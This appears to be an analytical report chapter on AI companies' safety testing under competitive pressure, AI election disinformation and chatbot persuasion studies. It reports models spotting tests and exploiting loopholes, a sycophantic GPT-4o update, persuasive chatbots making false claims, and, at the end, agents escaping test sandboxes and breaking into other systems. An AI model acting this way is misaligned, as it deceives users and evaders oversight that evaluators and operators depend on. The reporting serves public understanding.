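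- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to independent experts
- to support open criticism
- not to punish anyone who goes public after other routes have failed

The letter did not describe a specific rushed test, and The Washington Post called it "cryptic". Agreements like those the signatories opposed help explain both the lack of detail and why so many accounts of testing come from anonymous people. Even insiders may have incomplete information. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

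### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Its sources were eight OpenAI staff members and outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3, a new model built for step-by-step reasoning. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

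The people who described the GPT-4o tests had not given a reason, but these sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is the most direct claim by insiders that competition shortened safety tests, but no published account gives a date on which a rival's announcement led OpenAI to drop a planned test.

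The Financial Times reported two other shortcomings. OpenAI had said it would test how dangerous someone could make a model by training it further on, for example, biological data. Such tests need custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. The company also ran some tests on "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training is complete, so the model it released was not exactly the one testers had examined. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

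OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that automated tests had saved a lot of time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody has set a standard for how much extra training such a test should include.

The argument about automation is partly convincing. OpenAI's staff had to invent many of their tests for GPT-4, and they could reuse them for later models. A program can also ask a model thousands of dangerous questions and grade the answers without waiting for an expert to read them. A week of testing the fifth or sixth model of a kind might therefore involve about as much checking as six months of testing the first.

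But automation does little to speed up the slowest tests. An expert still needs time to assemble biological data and judge what the retrained model can do. Human uplift trials, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without, also take time. If OpenAI had skipped the extra training for its newer models, better software would not be the reason. The drop in testing time from months to days probably comes partly from better software and partly from a decision to do less testing.

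Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently with real users, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Developers would need more time, or much better methods, just to be as confident as they were in 2023.

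### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat competing models on standard tests "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, although it had promised governments three times since 2023 to report on the safety of its most capable models. On April 2 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

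The next day Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. Google had also called Bard "experimental" in 2023. The label was no more convincing this time, because Google had just opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model to more people "asap", as TIME reported.

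Google published a short model card 22 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its word. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the public release.

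A company may have run its safety tests even if it publishes the report late. Google evidently did a good deal of testing, and nobody has contradicted its statement that it did this before the launch. The delay still mattered because outside experts could not object to the results until millions of people were already using the model.

Other companies had similar lapses that year:

- OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. The company said that it had tested the tool rigorously beforehand.
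- OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" because some of the company's other models were more capable.
- Meta published a card for Llama 4 that safety researchers criticised as too short and vague.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and TIME wrote on August 29 that there still wasn't one.

Soon after Grok 4 launched, Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, said the company had tested it for dangerous abilities, but xAI had not published the results. It has since released a model card dated August 20. Outsiders had less evidence of testing for Grok 4 than in the other cases, because at launch they had only an adviser's word that xAI had run any such tests.

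Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that break even these basic promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". His claim is too strong, because although a company in a hurry may well put off writing up test results, which takes staff time, so may a company that no longer expects anyone to complain. The four cases from February to April came soon after the Trump administration took office in January 2025 and made clear that it wanted lighter regulation.

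OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o on August 8, 2024, nearly three months after the launch. President Biden was still in office, and the company had made its promise to the White House only about a year earlier, so the change of government cannot be the whole explanation either.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, sometimes about harmful ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

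OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said problems with a model's behaviour would be a reason to block future releases.

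OpenAI had two kinds of evidence, its testers' doubts and its users' approval, and gave more weight to the approval. It did not blame a deadline or a competitor, and nobody has shown that it shortened a test. Competition could encourage this kind of mistake even when a company has plenty of time, because users may leave a chatbot that disagrees with them for one that doesn't. A company without rivals would also want satisfied users, but would risk less by annoying them.

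During OpenAI's next rush later that year, some of its staff apparently had the same worry. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reports that they raised concerns about relying more on user feedback, but does not identify them.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to wide praise. Two weeks later, on December 1, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, the phrase Google's leaders had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving the chatbot (Fortune (2025)). But OpenAI had declared a code red several times before to focus staff on one goal, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

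OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The company had planned to launch it later in the month but moved the date forward because of Gemini 3, according to a Verge report cited in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025). Some employees reportedly asked to delay the release so that they could improve the model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*).

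OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Google (Axios (2025), in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*). Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week". The company had worked on the model for many months, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, so it must have existed before Altman's memo. Simo added that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed" (Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

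The two accounts don't really conflict. OpenAI could have built GPT-5.2 long before Gemini 3 came out and still have moved the launch forward by a week or two because of it. If it did, this would be the clearest case since Bard of a rival's release changing a launch date. But there is no sign that safety work suffered. Nobody has said what OpenAI had planned to do with the lost days, and the reports do not suggest that the employees who wanted a delay were worried about danger. The code red delayed several projects, but the ones that reporters named, such as advertising, were commercial products rather than safety work.

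### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The best documentary evidence that competition lowers standards is in the companies' own safety frameworks, several of which now permit lower standards in response to competition. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

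OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times report. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

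There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from company B's model, company A protects fewer people by refusing the same help, and it may lose customers to B.

Every company can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the least careful developer, which would then set the standard for all of them. At least one developer will nearly always have poor safeguards. A second unsafe model also adds to the risk, since it may be cheaper or better at the dangerous task than the first.

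In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause development, even if it had to do so alone, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

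In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one expert reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta had weakened its own. They complained that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

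Stuart Russell, a panel member, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (Future of Life Institute). His description is harsher than the clauses, since OpenAI's version would still require the company to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's reasoning is probably sincere, and it is also what one would expect in a race to the bottom. If Gan's model of three labs is roughly right, a pause by Anthropic alone would have done some good, but much less than a common rule.

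These clauses show that companies are willing to lower their standards if their rivals do, and expect the public to accept competition as a reason. They are not evidence that any company has yet released a model under such a clause. A company may also have decided that an honest conditional promise was better than an absolute one that nobody believed it would keep.

Some changes to the frameworks had little obvious connection with rivals, and others made the rules stricter. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk to test for before a release. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of use and by looking for abuse. That weakened a precaution against disinformation, but OpenAI did not give competition as the reason. Google later added manipulation, which OpenAI had just dropped, to its framework, along with models that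 pursue goals their makers did not intend. This suggests that competition does not always push standards down.

### How outsiders score the companies

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using the American scale from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six results.

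| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
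| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F |

The index's risk assessment grades are the most relevant to rushed testing. Reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of dangers, despite its reputation for hurrying. But no company had run human uplift trials on the main models in the index, and almost none had let an independent body check its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The delay matters because loss of control can begin before a model is released.

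The institute is not a neutral judge of the industry. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and its president, Max Tegmark, told the Los Angeles Times in December 2025 that the lack of regulation puts AI companies in "a race to the bottom" (Magzter). Its staff chose the indicators, though outside experts gave the grades. The experts applied no fixed weights, so two of them could give quite different grades for the same evidence.

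A bigger problem is that the experts relied mostly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little safety work or just doesn't disclose it. Only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, and they have the five highest scores.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter, repeatable method. The researchers turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently answered every question, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with colleagues.

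The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models against all the dangers listed in the promises. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI missed that point and four others.

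The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two-thirds. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but with eleven zeros it could not have been higher than about 21%.) Some companies may have good security but prefer not to describe it, since the details could help a thief.

Under this method, a company scores points for publishing a document, whatever the quality of the work behind it. Google got its 77% three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI came first in the year it shortened its tests of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can tell whether the companies took the actions they were scored on because of their promises or would have taken them anyway.

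### Whether the companies under most pressure score worst

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete most openly for first place, and they have the three highest scores in the index. OpenAI declared an emergency over a competitor's model, and seven months later it still had one of the best grades for risk assessment. If competition were the main cause of weak safety work, the companies under the most pressure should score worst, but whether they do depends on which companies those are.

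But a company that is behind may be under more pressure than one narrowly ahead, like the weak teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and his colleagues. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are trying to catch up, and all three failed.

Other differences between the companies could produce the same ranking. The three leaders have had longer to build safety teams and can afford more staff. Anthropic markets itself partly on its reputation for caution. The four weakest companies without a published framework are Chinese or French, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own choices. One explanation for Apple's last place in the study by Wang and colleagues is that it signed the promises a year after the first companies did and had only five months to publish anything about them.

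A ranking cannot settle whether competition weakens safety, because competition might lower every company's standards equally and leave their order unchanged. Changes in grades over time are more useful. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, four received lower grades the second time, three received the same grade and only Meta improved.

Changes to the index may explain some of what looks like a general decline during an intense race. The institute added two indicators in July, on military work and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. Reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors also lowered xAI's overall grade. This was a serious failure of safeguards, but it does not show that xAI had spent less time on testing than before.

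### What the public record leaves out

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments risk choosing the wrong rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The same delay affects the argument about rushed releases. If a shorter test misses a dangerous ability, months may pass before anyone discovers it, and by then the company will have replaced the model.

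No one publishes figures for how long companies test their models, either. The comparison between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 comes from anonymous people at one company, and no similar figures exist for Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that work on responsible AI was growing but not keeping pace with how fast companies put AI into use. That finding covers the whole field, and it would be true even if every company tested each model for as long as it used to, because there are now many more models and users.

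Some evidence suggests that tests still influence companies' decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Companies that ignored their test results would not have added these safeguards while their rivals were selling similar models.

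The British lawmakers who criticised Google asked the company to name the outside bodies that test each model and to publish the exact dates of the tests. If every developer did this, anyone could check whether tests became shorter when a rival released something new.

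## What became of the fear of AI disinformation

Gary Marcus warned in late 2022 that AI would make falsehoods almost free to produce, and he was right about the price. In January 2024 a New Orleans street magician cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Making the recording took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

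AI disinformation can damage an election only if a model can make falsehoods convincing, someone wants to use it that way, voters see the falsehoods, and seeing them changes what voters believe or do. Marcus's forecast was mostly about production. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on the other steps, and it is less alarming.

### The elections of 2024

By May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. That summer they confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) in the British general election and 11 in the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. IET's *Researchers find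 no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they concluded AI had not meaningfully affected the results of the British, French or European Parliament elections.

In written evidence to the British parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons: there was little misleading AI content compared with the false statements that politicians and social media influencers made themselves, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them. The US election had more examples, including bot farms that imitated American voters, but DIGIT reported that the researchers again lacked evidence that these measurably affected the result.

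In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every use of AI that WIRED magazine had recorded in that year's elections worldwide. They sorted the 78 cases by intent, then estimated what each deceptive one would have cost to make without AI.

The paper found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them out. In the other 39, an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert could have produced similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. "Cheap fakes", which people make by cropping, slowing or re-cutting real footage, were also much more common than AI content. They appeared seven times as often among the false claims about the US election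 that the News Literacy Project documented. In one cheap fake, someone cut the word "not" out of a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

This is good evidence about individual fakes but weaker evidence against Marcus, who was worried about volume. A few hundred dollars is little to spend on one video, but ten thousand videos at that price would cost millions. WIRED's list also contains only the cases somebody noticed, and AI-written text is easy to miss because it can look like an ordinary person's post. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not bring a flood of false content, so they were in effect evaluating their own forecast.

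The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the last weeks before the US vote: the invented claims about pet-eating and the falsehoods about federal hurricane relief.

### The argument that the fear was overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had expected roughly this outcome in *Misinformation reloaded*. They use "misinformation" for both deliberate and accidental falsehoods. They reasoned that a larger supply would change little because free falsehoods are already plentiful online and people who want them can find enough. Nobody reads most of these falsehoods, and the average user consumes very few. A small group of very active people, usually strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption.

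Attention is also limited, so an extra million false posts mostly compete with the existing ones for the same readers. Better fakes don't change this, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. AI can also improve reliable news, which is much more common, so it would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before falsehoods took a larger share of attention. Personalising falsehoods wouldn't help much either, because the propagandist still has to pay to reach each person and personalised political messages have small effects.

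The argument held up well in 2024, but Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media and said they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere. The argument is probably also weaker just after a terrorist attack, when people badly want news that reliable sources don't have yet. In February 2026 the Turing Institute's security researchers warned that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after such events (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

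The most serious gap is in the treatment of chatbots themselves. In 2023 the three researchers mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might one day form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. Anyone who controlled what a popular chatbot said would already have an audience and wouldn't need to pay for distribution.

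### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

Chatbots are effective at changing people's minds when people discuss an issue with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the model moved people 9.4 points towards its side in the average set-up. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move them 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

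Telling a model about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that models would win people over by tailoring their arguments to each person. An instruction to use facts and evidence helped most, making the models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an overlapping team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. After the debaters had received coaching, the researchers made the AI write as briefly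 and slowly as a person, and its lead disappeared.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to change a vote in November, though one on the eve of an election might do more.

Elections also depend on whether people act on their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. In the second, AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign, and the effect was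 concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using a chatbot to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

Experiments during real campaigns gave similar results. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to its abstract, the chatbots changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. However, the 2,306 American participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real political settings.

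### More claims and more false ones

The evidence so far is about persuasion, which isn't the same as disinformation. A chatbot that changes someone's mind with true facts has arguably helped them. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made, using an AI model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. These chatbots had been instructed to persuade, so they may have been less accurate than they would be when answering an ordinary question.

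The checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

| Comparison | More persuasive version | Less persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts or told something else | 62% of claims accurate | 78% accurate |
| Estimated most persuasive set-up or the average one | 29.7% of claims inaccurate | 16.0% inaccurate |

Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-3.5, which came out more than two years earlier.

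False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one in Nature, said "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

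That is only mildly reassuring, because the people in these experiments couldn't tell the difference. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener felt lied to (0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two smaller experiments that tested deception more directly. A misleading AI-written article influenced the reasoning of 1,223 participants whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. Correcting the article afterwards worked much better than warning people about AI in advance.

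The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries of the Nature study, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-wing candidate, despite instructions to stick to facts.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

One weakness of all the persuasion experiments above is that researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody has to talk about politics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).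 The other groups had a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of secret persuasion moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by about 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by about one. The one-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

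The secret campaign mostly failed because the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of users in the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of users still never saw it mentioned. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, a quarter of what it wrote in the open conversation. Users with more openings for the subject saw more of the arguments but did not change their minds any more than the other users did.

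The experiment doesn't rule out that a more determined effort could persuade more users. Velez and his colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, told it to be restrained, and did not train a model for persuasion. They also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier than changing a vote for president. On balance, the experiment is the best evidence so far that chatbots persuade their everyday users much less than they persuade people in a laboratory. It also fits the argument of Simon, Altay and Mercier, because people's lack of interest in politics limited the chatbot's effect.

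People are more likely to notice when a chatbot raises a subject more often. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and people noticed immediately.

### The midterms of November 2026

American campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024, when one could have called the fear of AI disinformation mostly mistaken. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000.

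The number of such ads grew quickly late in the campaign. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, knew of 33, of which 20 had first been shown since the start of April (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By September 4 it had found at least 164, on which advertisers had spent just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By mid-October the totals were 220 ads and $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

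Some of these ads fabricate quotes from real people. Citizens for Sanity published six that mocked James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact described one in which a woman hurries her children past a lifelike Talarico as he says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist", which the real Talarico never said. In January, Senator John Cornyn had posted a fake video of Wesley Hunt, a rival in the Republican primary, as a "show dog" without disclosing that it was made with AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

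A viewer is unlikely to believe that Hunt competed in a dog show, and many of the AI ads were satire or used AI in place of stock footage. The $187 million therefore measures AI advertising, an unknown part of which was disinformation. The Talarico ad is a harder case because someone who has never heard him speak could easily take it as real, even if its makers call it a joke.

Labels would help such a viewer, but most ads had none. In May, 48% of the ads the Wesleyan researchers found carried a notice about AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that by October more than 70% of AI campaign videos lacked one. The true share without a label is probably higher, because the researchers found ads partly by searching for these notices and so were more likely to miss unlabelled ones.

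Many of the sponsors broke no rules. No federal regulation covers AI in political ads, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 28 states had passed laws on the subject by March, most of which require disclosure but don't ban anything.

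The ads' effect on voters is still unclear. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that their effect was "yet to be seen". The spending figures measure what sponsors paid to promote the ads, not how many viewers believed them or voted differently.

In the midterms, campaigns and political groups paid large sums to put AI video in front of voters, whereas Marcus had expected anonymous propagandists to flood the internet with nearly free text. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right that distribution is the expensive part, but that is less reassuring when the people making the falsehoods already have $187 million to distribute them.

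### How far competition between AI companies explains the harm

Competition between campaigns drove the midterm ads, though rivalry among AI companies probably gave the campaigns good video tools sooner. Showing that this rivalry also weakened the limits on those tools would require knowing which tools the campaigns used and whether the companies that made them had loosened a rule to keep up with a competitor. xAI's Grok did have weak limits on images, as the reports of sexual pictures of minors showed, but those pictures harmed the people in them rather than deceiving voters.

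Late in the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI had their chatbots refuse questions about the election. Perplexity, a smaller company whose chatbot searches the web, kept answering them and said its product was highly accurate, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted. In a race to the bottom, Google and OpenAI would have followed Perplexity, but they did not. They gave up very little by refusing, however, because few chatbot conversations are about elections. Even in late September 2026, with the midterms weeks away, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

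More worryingly, an ordinary product update, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and his colleagues found that this change in training increased persuasiveness more than they would expect from building a model with 100 times the computing power. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk to test for before release.

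OpenAI probably did not set out to make GPT-4o better at winning arguments, but it could have done so indirectly. People feel they learn as much from false claims as from true ones. A company that trains its models on users' approval, as OpenAI did for the flattering update that April, may therefore reward long, confident answers full of factual claims, whether or not the claims are true. Competition for users could add to the temptation to train models this way, as with the flattery, but so far this is only a plausible mechanism.

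The less careful companies' models are also not necessarily the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Velez and his colleagues cite it as finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to persuade people most, although Anthropic has the highest safety grade of the four companies.

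Competition can also protect users. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot secretly argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small (about 0.11 standard deviations for the last two), and these people sent about as many messages as everyone else. Still, a company that tried to steer its users' politics could lose some of them to a rival, a risk a monopolist would not face.

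### Models that anyone can download

A company's safeguards, however strict, cover only its own products. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes had little impact on 2024 elections* pointed out that many commercial voice-cloning tools try to prevent impersonation, but anyone who wants to get around that can use open-source ones.

The same applies to persuasion. Hackenburg and his colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 replies at every turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted was most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

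The result is a little less frightening than it sounds, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could have refused to supply. A propagandist could probably train a downloadable model instead, but would also need the conversations to train it on, which came from a study with tens of thousands of paid participants.

If a determined group can build such a system without help from any leading company, an agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to be careful about persuasion would do less good than a similar agreement about loss of control, though it would still cover the chatbots most people use. When Meta released the first LLaMA in 2023, several news outlets reported fears of a flood of false content. After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had seen no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or any other language model to persuade voters on a large scale.

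## AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026

Loss of control over AI, unlike disinformation, can happen without anyone intending it. People have feared both since 2022. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from the closed computer systems used to test them and had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the software around them, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that the company and a contractor had left open by mistake. Critics soon accused OpenAI of being in too much of a hurry to monitor its own tests. Two of its employees had warned executives about the monitoring months earlier.

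### From a German wiki to Hugging Face

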